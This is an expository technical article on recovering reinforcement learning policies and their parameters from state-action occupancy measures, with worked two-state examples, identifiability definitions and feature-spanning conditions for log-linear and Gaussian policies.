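# When a policy's parameters can be recovered from its state-action distribution

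## Policies, occupancy measures and what it means to identify parameters

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In most modern systems, a long vector of numbers called parameters determines the policy; in a neural network, these are the weights and biases. An outside observer rarely has access to the parameters and sees only the situations the agent gets into and what it does there. Parameter identification means determining whether the distribution over these situations and actions is compatible with one parameter vector or with many.

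Whether a policy's parameters can be recovered from its behaviour matters to people who copy models and to people who check them. Developers commonly copy a model by distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reported that the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US agencies, in a joint advisory that SecureWorld covered in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), called this practice the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy. The goal of distillation is a copy that behaves like the target, whatever its weights. The goal of parameter extraction is to recover the target's own parameters, which is impossible if unrelated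 parameter vectors produce the same behaviour, however much data the attacker collects. An auditor who wants to confirm that a hosted service runs the model it advertises faces the same obstacle, because any other parameter vector with the same behaviour would pass the same test. The method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which compares a coding agent's behaviour with reference recordings of the advertised model, therefore provides evidence about behaviour but does not attest to the remote weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that checks on outputs alone have little robustness against realistic substitutions, because similar language models behave alike.

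### The decision process and the policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) traces the model to work by Bellman in 1957. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution $\mu$ over states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward $r(s,a)$. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects the reward and moves to a new state. The process is called Markov because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action.

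A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A stochastic policy may randomise over actions. If the sets of states and actions are finite, a policy is a table with one row per state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy "stationary" if its choice depends only on the current state. A policy could also depend on the whole history of the run, but this never raises the best achievable reward, since some stationary policy is always optimal.

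A parametric policy $\pi_\theta$ is one that a vector $\theta$ of real numbers determines. The simplest kind, the tabular softmax policy, stores one score $\theta_{sa}$ for each pair of state and action and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{sa}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{sa'}}}.$$

A higher score makes an action likelier, though no finite score makes it certain.

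Rewards further in the future usually count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to leaving rewards unweighted and ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with the same discounting:

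$$d_\theta(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\,q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \dots\,\bigr],$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi_\theta$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. That probability covers the draw of the starting state, the agent's own randomness and the environment's. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the entries sum to one. In the picture of a run with a random end, $d_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair before the run stops. Other names in the literature are state-action frequency, visitation measure and on-policy distribution. Some writers, among them Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the factor $1-\gamma$. Their version is a rescaled copy and carries the same information.

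Summing over actions gives the state occupancy $d_\theta(s)$, and the two are related by $d_\theta(s,a) = d_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. A visited state is one with positive state occupancy. State occupancies also obey a balance condition,

$$d_\theta(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d_\theta(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a'),$$

because an agent in state $s$ either started there or arrived from somewhere.

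Reinforcement learning theorists often use the occupancy measure because expected reward is linear in it. The expected discounted reward, multiplied by the same factor $1-\gamma$, equals $\sum_{s,a} d_\theta(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected discounted reward under every reward function. The converse also holds, because when the reward is one for a single state-action pair and zero elsewhere, the sum equals the occupancy measure of that pair.

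### A machine with two states

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. Stay keeps the agent where it is, and switch sends it to the other state. Every run starts in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. A stationary policy consists of two numbers, the probability $p_1$ of switching in state 1 and the probability $p_2$ of switching in state 2.

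The occupancy measure has four entries, and the steps of a run contribute to them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For example, an agent that always switches is in state 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the pair (1, switch) gets 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The pair (2, switch) gets the remaining 1/3, and the two stay pairs get nothing. The balance condition gives one equation per state, so the four entries have two degrees of freedom, the same number as $p_1$ and $p_2$. Karwowski and colleagues show that the number of degrees of freedom for any finite process is $|S|(|A|-1)$. Because the numbers match, it may be possible to recover $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the occupancy measure, but this isn't guaranteed. Recovering the parameters $\theta$ behind $p_1$ and $p_2$ is a separate problem.

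### From parameters to data

Three maps lead from the parameters to what an observer has on file:

$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_\theta \;\longrightarrow\; d_\theta \;\longrightarrow\; (s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n).$$

Information can disappear at every arrow.

Different parameter vectors can produce the same policy. For example, adding 5 to both softmax scores in state 1 leaves every probability unchanged, and so does swapping two hidden neurons of a network together with their connections. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, call a parametrisation regular if small parameter changes can move the policy in every possible direction. Tabular softmax is regular in this sense but has infinitely many parameter vectors for each policy, so regularity does not imply that a policy's parameters are unique.

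An occupancy measure does not record what the agent would do in states it never visits, although in visited states dividing the state-action occupancy by the state occupancy gives the action probabilities. It also omits the order of events. Suppose an agent on the two-state machine tosses a fair coin before each run and then either stays at every step or switches at every step. Its occupancy measure is 1/2 on (1, stay), 1/3 on (1, switch), 0 on (2, stay) and 1/6 on (2, switch). A memoryless agent with $p_1 = 2/5$ and $p_2 = 1$ has the same occupancy measure. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates a general result from earlier work that every policy, with memory or without, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Whole trajectories could distinguish the two agents, since the coin-tosser never mixes staying and switching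 within a run, but the occupancy measure does not preserve that information.

In practice, we have only a finite sample from the occupancy measure. Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2019), in *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments*, model the data as $n$ independent pairs, with each state drawn from the state occupancy and each action from the policy. Observed frequencies only approximate the true ones, so parameter vectors with nearly equal occupancy measures are hard to tell apart. The problem is worst for rarely visited states. With a discount factor of 0.5, a state that no run can reach before step 10 has a state occupancy of at most $0.5^{10}$, just under one in a thousand, so a sample of a few hundred pairs will probably miss it.

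More data shrinks this sampling error but cannot separate parameters that the earlier maps send to the same output. Statisticians therefore treat identification and estimation as separate problems. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes identification as the question of whether one could, in principle, recover the parameters if one knew the distribution exactly. Estimation comes afterwards, and no estimator can be consistent for a parameter that is not identifiable.

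### What "identifiable" can mean

The occupancy measure is a probability distribution, so statisticians' existing terms for identifiability apply to it. The equivalence class of a parameter vector is the set of all vectors that produce the same occupancy measure. Definitions of identifiability differ in how large these classes may be and in whether they allow exceptions. The two-state machine can illustrate all of these definitions using the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and turns any real number into a probability.

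Parameters are identifiable, in the strict sense, if no two different vectors in the allowed set produce the same occupancy measure. For example, $\theta$ is identifiable if the agent switches with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ in both states, because every run begins in state 1 and any change in $\theta$ changes how often the agent switches there. Metelli and colleagues assume that different parameter vectors always produce different policies, and they point out that their method can fail otherwise. The method tests, one parameter at a time, whether setting it to zero makes the data significantly less likely. If two parameters are interchangeable, either can compensate when the other is set to zero, so neither test shows a significant drop in likelihood, and the method leaves both out of the set of parameters under the agent's control.

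Local identifiability is a weaker condition, requiring only that no other vector in a small neighbourhood produce the same occupancy measure. If the agent switches with probability $\sigma(\theta^2)$, the values 2 and −2 give identical behaviour, but no other value near 2 does. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) shows that under weak regularity conditions, local identifiability is equivalent to invertibility of the information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small parameter changes. Identifiability also depends on which parameter values are allowed. If $\theta$ is known to be positive, it can be recovered uniquely from the same behaviour.

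Parameters are identifiable up to symmetry if each equivalence class contains only one vector and its images under a known list of symmetries. The four softmax scores of the two-state machine are identifiable in this sense, because behaviour determines the difference between the two scores in each state, and adding the same constant to both leaves that difference unchanged. Each equivalence class is a plane in four-dimensional space and contains vectors arbitrarily close to the original, so the scores are not even locally identifiable until someone fixes the constants, say by setting the score for "stay" to zero in both states. If the list of symmetries is finite, the parameters are still locally identifiable. Statistical models with $r$ hidden classes, for example, have $r!$ equivalent labellings, and Allman and colleagues consider identifiability up to relabelling largely sufficient in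 practice, at least for maximum-likelihood estimation. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, also define identifiability up to symmetry, calling a network's parameters identifiable if only reorderings of neurons and rescalings that cancel out leave its function unchanged.

Generic identifiability permits exceptions if they form a set of measure zero, such as a line in a plane. If the agent switches with probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$ in state 1 and $\sigma(\theta_1\theta_2)$ in state 2, its behaviour determines $\theta_1$ and the product $\theta_1\theta_2$, and hence $\theta_2$, except on the line $\theta_1 = 0$, where $\theta_2$ has no effect. Allman and colleagues use this notion to explain how statisticians had for decades fitted mixtures of yes-or-no variables, for instance to classify bacteria, although the parameters of these models are not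 strictly identifiable. They are generically identifiable, so a parameter vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoids the exceptional set with probability one. Trained parameters are not random draws, however, and a training penalty that pushes superfluous weights to exactly zero could set $\theta_1$ to zero.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that identifiable parameters fill some open region of parameter space for every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer. ReLU networks are a common type whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. This result is weaker than a generic one, because an open region has positive volume but the rest of the space may have positive volume too.

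Counting parameters also isn't enough to show that they can be identified. Allman and colleagues recall a model by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 degrees of freedom of distributions over four such observations. But the distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so a typical parameter vector shares its distribution with infinitely many others.

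## From the occupancy measure back to the policy

An observer who has an agent's occupancy measure can recover the probability of each action in any visited state with one division, without knowing the reward, the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Since expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, a planning algorithm can find the best occupancy measure by linear programming and then use the same division to convert it into a policy.

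### The flow equations

The conversion rests on the balance condition, which gives one linear equation per state. For a table of numbers $x(s,a)$, these flow equations are

$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and Müller and Montúfar prove the converse, that any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. No separate constraint is needed to make the entries sum to one, because adding up the equations for all states gives $(1-\gamma)$ times the total on the left and $1-\gamma$ on the right.

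For the two-state machine, the flow equations simplify to

$$x(1,\text{stay}) + 2\,x(1,\text{switch}) - x(2,\text{switch}) = 1, \qquad x(2,\text{stay}) + 2\,x(2,\text{switch}) = x(1,\text{switch}).$$

An observer who knows how the machine works can therefore calculate the two "stay" entries by measuring only how often the agent switches in each state.

Because the equations are linear, a weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. The coin-tossing agent's occupancy measure in the previous section is the average of those for always staying and always switching, so some memoryless agent must have the same occupancy measure.

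### Dividing by the state occupancy

To find that agent, set

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)} \quad \text{wherever } d(s) > 0.$$

In a state with zero occupancy, the fraction is undefined and the policy can use any action probabilities. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites this correspondence between policies and occupancy measures as Theorem 6.9.1 of Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

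To see that the new policy really has the occupancy measure $d$, note that $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ holds in every state, since both sides are zero in unvisited ones. Substituting this into the flow equations gives

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

The policy's own state occupancy satisfies the same equation, and the equation has only one solution. If it had two, their difference $\delta$ would satisfy $\delta(s) = \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \delta(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,P(s \mid s',a')$. The transition probabilities out of each state sum to one, so the sum of the absolute values of $\delta$ would be at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below one, $\delta$ must be zero everywhere.

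If there are at least two actions, a policy is therefore the only memoryless policy with its occupancy measure exactly when it visits every state. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove one direction in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If two policies visit every state and have the same occupancy measure, they also have the same state occupancies, so dividing the occupancy measure by the state occupancies gives the same action probabilities for both. Conversely, if a policy never visits some state, changing its action probabilities there doesn't affect the occupancy measure, because the argument above holds for any choice of probabilities in unvisited states.

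Each unvisited state leaves $|A|-1$ probabilities free, so a policy that misses $k$ states shares its occupancy measure with a $k(|A|-1)$-dimensional family of policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that all members of such a family agree in the states they visit. They can differ completely in the other states, which limits what an auditor can conclude from behaviour.

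Several conditions guarantee that every state is visited. According to Müller and Montúfar, it is enough that runs can start in any state, or that every action can lead from any state to any other. Skalse and Abate instead require the policy to give each action a positive probability, which is enough when every state can be reached by some sequence of actions. Tabular softmax policies with finite scores always meet this requirement, so in such environments the occupancy measure determines their action probabilities even if runs always start in the same state.

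### Solving the two-state machine

In the two-state machine, the balance condition for state 2 is $d(2) = \tfrac12\,[\,d(1)\,p_1 + d(2)\,(1-p_2)\,]$, which simplifies to $(1+p_2)\,d(2) = p_1\,d(1)$. The two state occupancies sum to one, so

$$d(1) = \frac{1+p_2}{1+p_1+p_2}, \qquad d(2) = \frac{p_1}{1+p_1+p_2}.$$

Multiplying by the action probabilities gives the full occupancy measure. The table shows it for a few policies.

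| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | (1, stay) | (1, switch) | (2, stay) | (2, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9834 | 0.0099 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.9839 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 |
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, dividing 0.375 by 0.75 and 0.125 by 0.25 recovers $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$. In the last row, the agent never leaves state 1, so $p_2$ could be anything.

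The policies of this machine form a square, with $p_1$ on one axis and $p_2$ on the other. Its occupancy measures form a triangle, because all the policies on the edge $p_1 = 0$ have the same occupancy measure. Everywhere else the correspondence is one-to-one.

### Rarely visited states

Policies close to that edge are recoverable in principle but hard to recover in practice. If $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, state 2 has an occupancy of only 0.0066. Raising $p_2$ to 0.6 then changes no entry of the occupancy measure by more than 0.0009, whereas the same change with $p_1 = 0.5$ moves one entry by 0.03. With $p_1 = 0.01$, even going from $p_2 = 0$ to $p_2 = 1$ moves no entry by more than 0.01. Recovering $p_2$ by division means dividing one very small number by another, so a small error in either becomes a large error in the result.

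Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound on how bad this can get. For any two occupancy measures $d_1$ and $d_2$ and the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ recovered from them,

$$\lVert \pi_1 - \pi_2 \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\,(1+|A|)}}{d_{\min}}\; \lVert d_1 - d_2 \rVert,$$

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest state occupancy that any policy produces in any state. Mathematicians call a map with such a bound Lipschitz continuous. The bound requires $d_{\min}$ to be positive, which is the case if every state has a positive starting probability, because $d(s)$ is always at least $(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)$. If half the runs of the two-state machine began in state 2, no state occupancy could fall below 0.25, and errors in the occupancy measure could grow by a factor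 of at most 9.8.

When all runs start in state 1, $d_{\min}$ is zero and the bound does not apply. But the proof by Ying and colleagues uses the lower bound for only one of the two policies, so it also gives a separate limit around each policy that visits every state. For $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, this limit is again 9.8. For $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, it is about 370. Changing $p_2$ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second case gives an actual ratio of about 140, which is within a factor of three of the limit.

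This is a realistic problem for trained agents. Every finite decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, and an agent that gets close to such a policy will rarely try other actions or visit the states they lead to. The derivative of the occupancy measure has the same weakness, because its response to a change in one state's action probabilities is proportional to that state's occupancy.

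### When the observer sees no actions

Suppose the observer now sees only the state occupancies, not the actions. These have $|S|-1$ degrees of freedom, while a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$, which is always more, so state occupancies alone do not determine most policies. On the two-state machine, state occupancies of 0.75 and 0.25 imply that $p_1 = (1+p_2)/3$. The agent could have $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, but it could also have $p_1 = 1/3$ and never switch back, or $p_1 = 2/3$ and always switch back. Some extreme occupancies do determine the policy. For example, state 2 reaches its maximum occupancy of 1/2 only if the agent switches to it at once and then stays there.

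State occupancies contain no information about the policy if actions don't affect transitions. For example, a program might recommend films to visitors who arrive in an order it can't affect. The state is the current visitor and the action is the recommendation. The balance condition for the state occupancies then has the same transition probabilities under every policy. It has only one solution, so all policies have the same state occupancy.

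An observer can learn more about the policy from transitions than from state frequencies alone. The frequencies of next states after a visited state $s$ are a mixture $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ with the action probabilities as weights. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can always solve for these weights if no action's distribution over next states is a linear combination of the other actions' distributions. The two-state machine meets this condition because staying and switching lead to different states. The condition fails if an action has the same next-state distribution as another action or as a random choice between two others.

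If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities either, they have to infer the actions and the dynamics together. Researchers in robotics do this with video, which is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of the motor commands. In latent action policy learning, a method by Schmidt and Jiang, one model takes two consecutive frames and labels the change between them. A second model predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the label. Training both to reduce the prediction error should make the labels correspond to actions. A policy trained on the labelled video then needs only a small set of recordings with known actions to translate labels into commands.

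Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives conditions under which the labels are right. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a finite set of actions and an objective that also penalises randomness in the labels. The next frame must be a deterministic function of the current frame and the action, and it must vary continuously with the current frame. Different actions must also have different effects in every state. These conditions ensure that state and action together determine the label, but a label could still mean "left" in one state and "right" in another. To rule that out, Lachapelle assumes that the set of states in which the agent takes a given action is connected, meaning in one piece. Finally, any two of these sets must overlap, or two actions could end up with the same label. Under these assumptions, and with at least as many labels as actions,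 each action gets its own label, so the policy is identifiable up to the names of its actions.

The assumptions exclude some ordinary cases. The states of the two-state machine are isolated points, so an observer could not tell from the transitions that leaving state 1 and leaving state 2 are the same action. Deterministic policies are also a problem. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, a sufficiently flexible model can predict the next frame without using the label, so the labels may carry no information. Lachapelle's restriction to continuous prediction models, together with the overlap condition, prevents this. Some randomness in the agent's choices therefore helps the observer, as it does with rarely visited states.

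### Policies with memory

When the agent has a memory, the division still gives a policy, but it differs from the one the agent follows. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) illustrates this with a process that has one state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it. Suppose an agent always continues twice and then stops. With a discount factor of 0.5, its three steps have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the stop accounts for 1/4 out of 7/4. Division therefore gives a memoryless agent that stops with probability 1/7 at every step. The two agents have the same occupancy measure, although the original's runs all last three steps and the memoryless agent's last seven on average.

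The general result for discounted processes from the previous section goes back at least to a 1988 proof by Borkar, which *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* cites. Laroche and colleagues extend it to processes without discounting if the occupancy measure is σ-finite, meaning that one can split the state-action pairs into countably many sets, each with finite occupancy. A discount factor below one guarantees this because it makes the total occupancy finite. Without discounting, an agent may return to a state infinitely often, so the division that recovers the policy becomes infinity over infinity, and a memoryless counterpart may not exist.

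A single discounted occupancy measure is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent uses memory. But the memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure depends on the discount factor. In the example, its stopping probability is 0.30 with a discount factor of 0.9, rather than 1/7. An agent without memory would give the same action probabilities for both discount factors in every state it visits, so a difference proves that the agent's choices depend on more than the current state. Matching probabilities don't rule out memory, because some agents with memory also produce them.

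The theorem assumes that the agent keeps no memory from one run to the next. An agent that keeps learning across runs has no fixed occupancy measure. Laroche and colleagues deal with this by treating a dataset of $N$ runs as if the agent had drawn one of $N$ policies at random before each run. The pooled data then correspond to a single memoryless policy, as in the coin-tossing example. An observer who records an agent while its developers are still updating it may therefore recover a policy that no version of the agent followed.

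### Agents that see only part of the state

Many agents can't see the full state either. A robot may have a camera that shows only what is in front of it, so that different places look alike. The usual model adds a table $\beta(o \mid s)$ with the probability of each observation $o$ in each state, and the agent chooses its actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid o)$. If the observer can see the states, dividing the occupancy measure gives the effective policy

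$$\tau(a \mid s) = \sum_o \beta(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o),$$

which averages over what the agent might have seen. Getting from $\tau$ back to $\pi$ is a further inversion.

In matrix form, the equation is $\tau = \beta\pi$, where $\beta$ has one row per state and one column per observation. If all states are visited, an observer who knows $\beta$ can recover every policy $\pi$ if and only if the columns of $\beta$ are linearly independent. The solution is then $\pi = (\beta^{\mathsf T}\beta)^{-1}\beta^{\mathsf T}\tau$. If the columns are dependent, some shift of action probabilities between observations cancels out in every state.

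For example, suppose the agent on the two-state machine sees a light that is red or green with equal probability, whatever the state. The two columns of $\beta$ are then identical. An agent that switches on red and stays on green has $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, and so does an agent that does the opposite. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, shown in the first row of the table above.

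Müller and Montúfar point out that the condition holds whenever the state determines the observation, even if many states produce the same observation and the agent cannot tell them apart. The formula then averages the effective policy over those states. But the condition always fails if there are more possible observations than states, as with a noisy sensor that has many readings.

A limited view can even make the observer's task easier. An agent that sees nothing at all must behave the same way in every state, so if it never switches in state 1, it would never switch in state 2 either. For a fully sighted agent, $p_2$ would be free in this case. In general, only the rows of $\beta$ for visited states matter, and their columns have to be linearly independent. The assumption that an agent is blind is also testable. Müller and Montúfar show that with two actions, a blind agent's occupancy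 measure must satisfy

$$d(1,\text{stay})\,d(2,\text{switch}) = d(1,\text{switch})\,d(2,\text{stay})$$

for every pair of states. An agent with $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$ fails this test, while the agents with the red and green light pass it, as their light tells them nothing about the state.

Müller and Montúfar also note that partial observability is sometimes a special case of a parametrised policy. The entries of $\pi(a \mid o)$ are the parameters, and $\beta$ determines how they combine into action probabilities in each state.

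## From the policy back to its parameters: when features span

Once an observer knows the action probabilities in every visited state, the remaining step is to find the parameters behind them. For policies that weight fixed features, this is a problem in linear algebra with a complete answer. Each pair of state and action has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ policy features, and the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')}}.$$

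*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) calls this a log-linear policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a simplified model of a language model in the last stage of training. The state is the prompt, the action is a complete response, and the features come from a fixed pretrained network.

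The observer has to know the features. Otherwise, for any invertible matrix $M$, the features $M\phi$ with weights $(M^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\theta$ would explain the behaviour just as well.

### The feature-spanning condition

The denominator is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when we divide one action probability by another. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)} = \theta\cdot\bigl[\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')\bigr].$$

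Each pair of actions in a visited state therefore gives one linear equation for $\theta$, and the observer can calculate its left-hand side. So $\theta$ is identifiable if and only if the feature differences $\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')$ from all visited states span the parameter space.

To prove this, suppose that $\theta$ and $\theta+\delta$ have the same occupancy measure. They then have the same action probabilities in visited states, and subtracting their equations shows that $\delta$ is orthogonal to every feature difference. If the differences span the space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the two parameter vectors are equal. If they don't span it, some nonzero $\delta$ is orthogonal to all of them. Adding this $\delta$ to $\theta$ changes every action's score in a visited state by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities there and hence the occupancy measure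 unchanged.

The proof assumes that both parameter vectors lead to the same visited states. This is true because a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so for any $\theta$ the agent visits exactly those states that some sequence of actions can reach from a possible starting state. The condition therefore holds for all parameter vectors or for none, and an observer who knows the features and the reachable states can check it before collecting any data. Local identifiability is no easier to achieve here, because each equivalence class is a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, with the same directions for every $\theta$.

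A state with $|A|$ actions has at most $|A|-1$ independent feature differences, since the differences from one fixed action determine all the others. An observer who sees $k$ visited states can therefore identify at most $k(|A|-1)$ parameters. Having fewer parameters makes them easier to identify but limits the policies the agent can represent. For example, in a problem with a single state, a log-linear policy with fewer than $|A|-1$ features cannot produce every distribution over actions.

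Feature differences also limit what developers can learn from human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, they train a language model on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that each choice depends on $\theta$ only through the feature difference between the two responses. If every response has its own score, the comparisons must connect all the responses to a prompt. Comparing A with B and C with D, for example, doesn't show how B scores relative to C. The occupancy measure has no such gaps, because it contains the probabilities of all actions in a visited state. For their performance guarantees, Han and colleagues also assume that the responses to every prompt differ in all identifiable directions. Identification doesn't require this of each state, because different states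 can contribute different directions.

### Two features and three features

Suppose the agent on the two-state machine switches with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot\phi(s))$. This is a softmax policy in which "stay" always has a score of zero, so the feature differences are simply the vectors $\phi(s)$. Let these be $(1,0)$ in state 1 and $(1,1)$ in state 2. The equations are then

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \theta_1, \qquad \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = \theta_1+\theta_2.$$

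An agent with $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$ must have $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = \log 1.5 \approx 0.405$. Finding $\theta_2$ requires both states.

Now let the features be $(1,0,0)$ in state 1 and $(1,1,2)$ in state 2. The same behaviour determines $\theta_1$ and the sum $\theta_2+2\theta_3$, but the direction $(0,2,-1)$ is orthogonal to both feature vectors, so adding any multiple of it to $\theta$ leaves the behaviour in these two states unchanged. The table shows three such parameter vectors. The last column gives the switching probability under each one in a third state with features $(1,1,0)$, which the agent never reaches.

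| $\theta$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.405, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| (0, 2.405, −1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| (0, −1.595, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

The three agents are indistinguishable on the original machine but would behave very differently in the third state. If the observer could start some runs there, the three feature vectors would span the space and the parameters would be identifiable.

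### Tabular scores and reference actions

The tabular softmax policy is a log-linear policy with one feature per state-action pair. As on the two-state machine, each visited state has one free direction, in which all its scores shift by the same constant. In an unvisited state, all $|A|$ scores are free.

A convention can remove the free direction in visited states. One option, which Han and colleagues describe as common for preference models, is to make the scores in each state sum to zero. Another is to choose a reference action and set its score to zero, so that the other scores are

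$$\theta_{sa} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_{\text{ref}} \mid s)}.$$

If an agent switches with probability 0.6, its scores for "stay" and "switch" are −0.203 and 0.203 under the first convention, and 0 and 0.405 under the second. The developer's file might instead contain 5 and 5.405.

Metelli and colleagues apply the reference-action convention to policies with a vector $\phi(s)$ of $q$ state features and a separate weight vector $\theta_a$ for each action, where the score is $\theta_a\cdot\phi(s)$. Adding the same vector to every $\theta_a$ leaves the policy unchanged, so the weights can vary in $q$ directions without affecting it. (They call this redundancy a rescaling, but multiplying all the weights by the same number generally changes the policy.) Setting the reference action's weights to zero removes these directions. The log of the ratio of action $a$'s probability to the reference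 action's is then $\theta_a\cdot\phi(s)$, so the weights are identifiable if and only if the feature vectors of visited states span all $q$ dimensions. Metelli and colleagues prove the "if" part. The "only if" part holds because, when the feature vectors don't span all $q$ dimensions, some nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them, and adding it to one action's weights doesn't change the policy in any visited state.

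Ordinary ways of coding a state can violate this condition. In one experiment by Metelli and colleagues, an agent moves in four directions on a 5×5 grid, and yes-or-no features indicate the agent's row and column and those of its goal. Using five features for each of the four coordinates would give 20 features, but the five for each coordinate always sum to one, so at most 17 are independent. With three actions besides the reference action, at least 9 of the 60 weights would be free. They chose their features to avoid this.

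They recommend first removing linearly dependent features, for example with principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations. This makes the weights of the new features identifiable, but it does not recover the weights of an agent trained with the old features.

### Linear Gaussian policies

Robots often need continuous actions, such as motor torque. A linear Gaussian policy draws the action from a normal distribution with mean $W\phi(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. The occupancy measure is then a density over actions instead of a table, but dividing it by the state occupancy still gives the distribution of actions in each visited state.

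Suppose first that $\Sigma$ is fixed and only $W$ is unknown. The observer knows the mean action $W\phi(s)$ in every visited state. If the feature vectors of these states span all $q$ dimensions, the means determine $W$. If they don't, some nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of the feature vectors, and adding it to any row of $W$ changes none of the means. The condition is the same as for softmax policies with state features, but no reference action is needed because the actions are numbers on a known scale.

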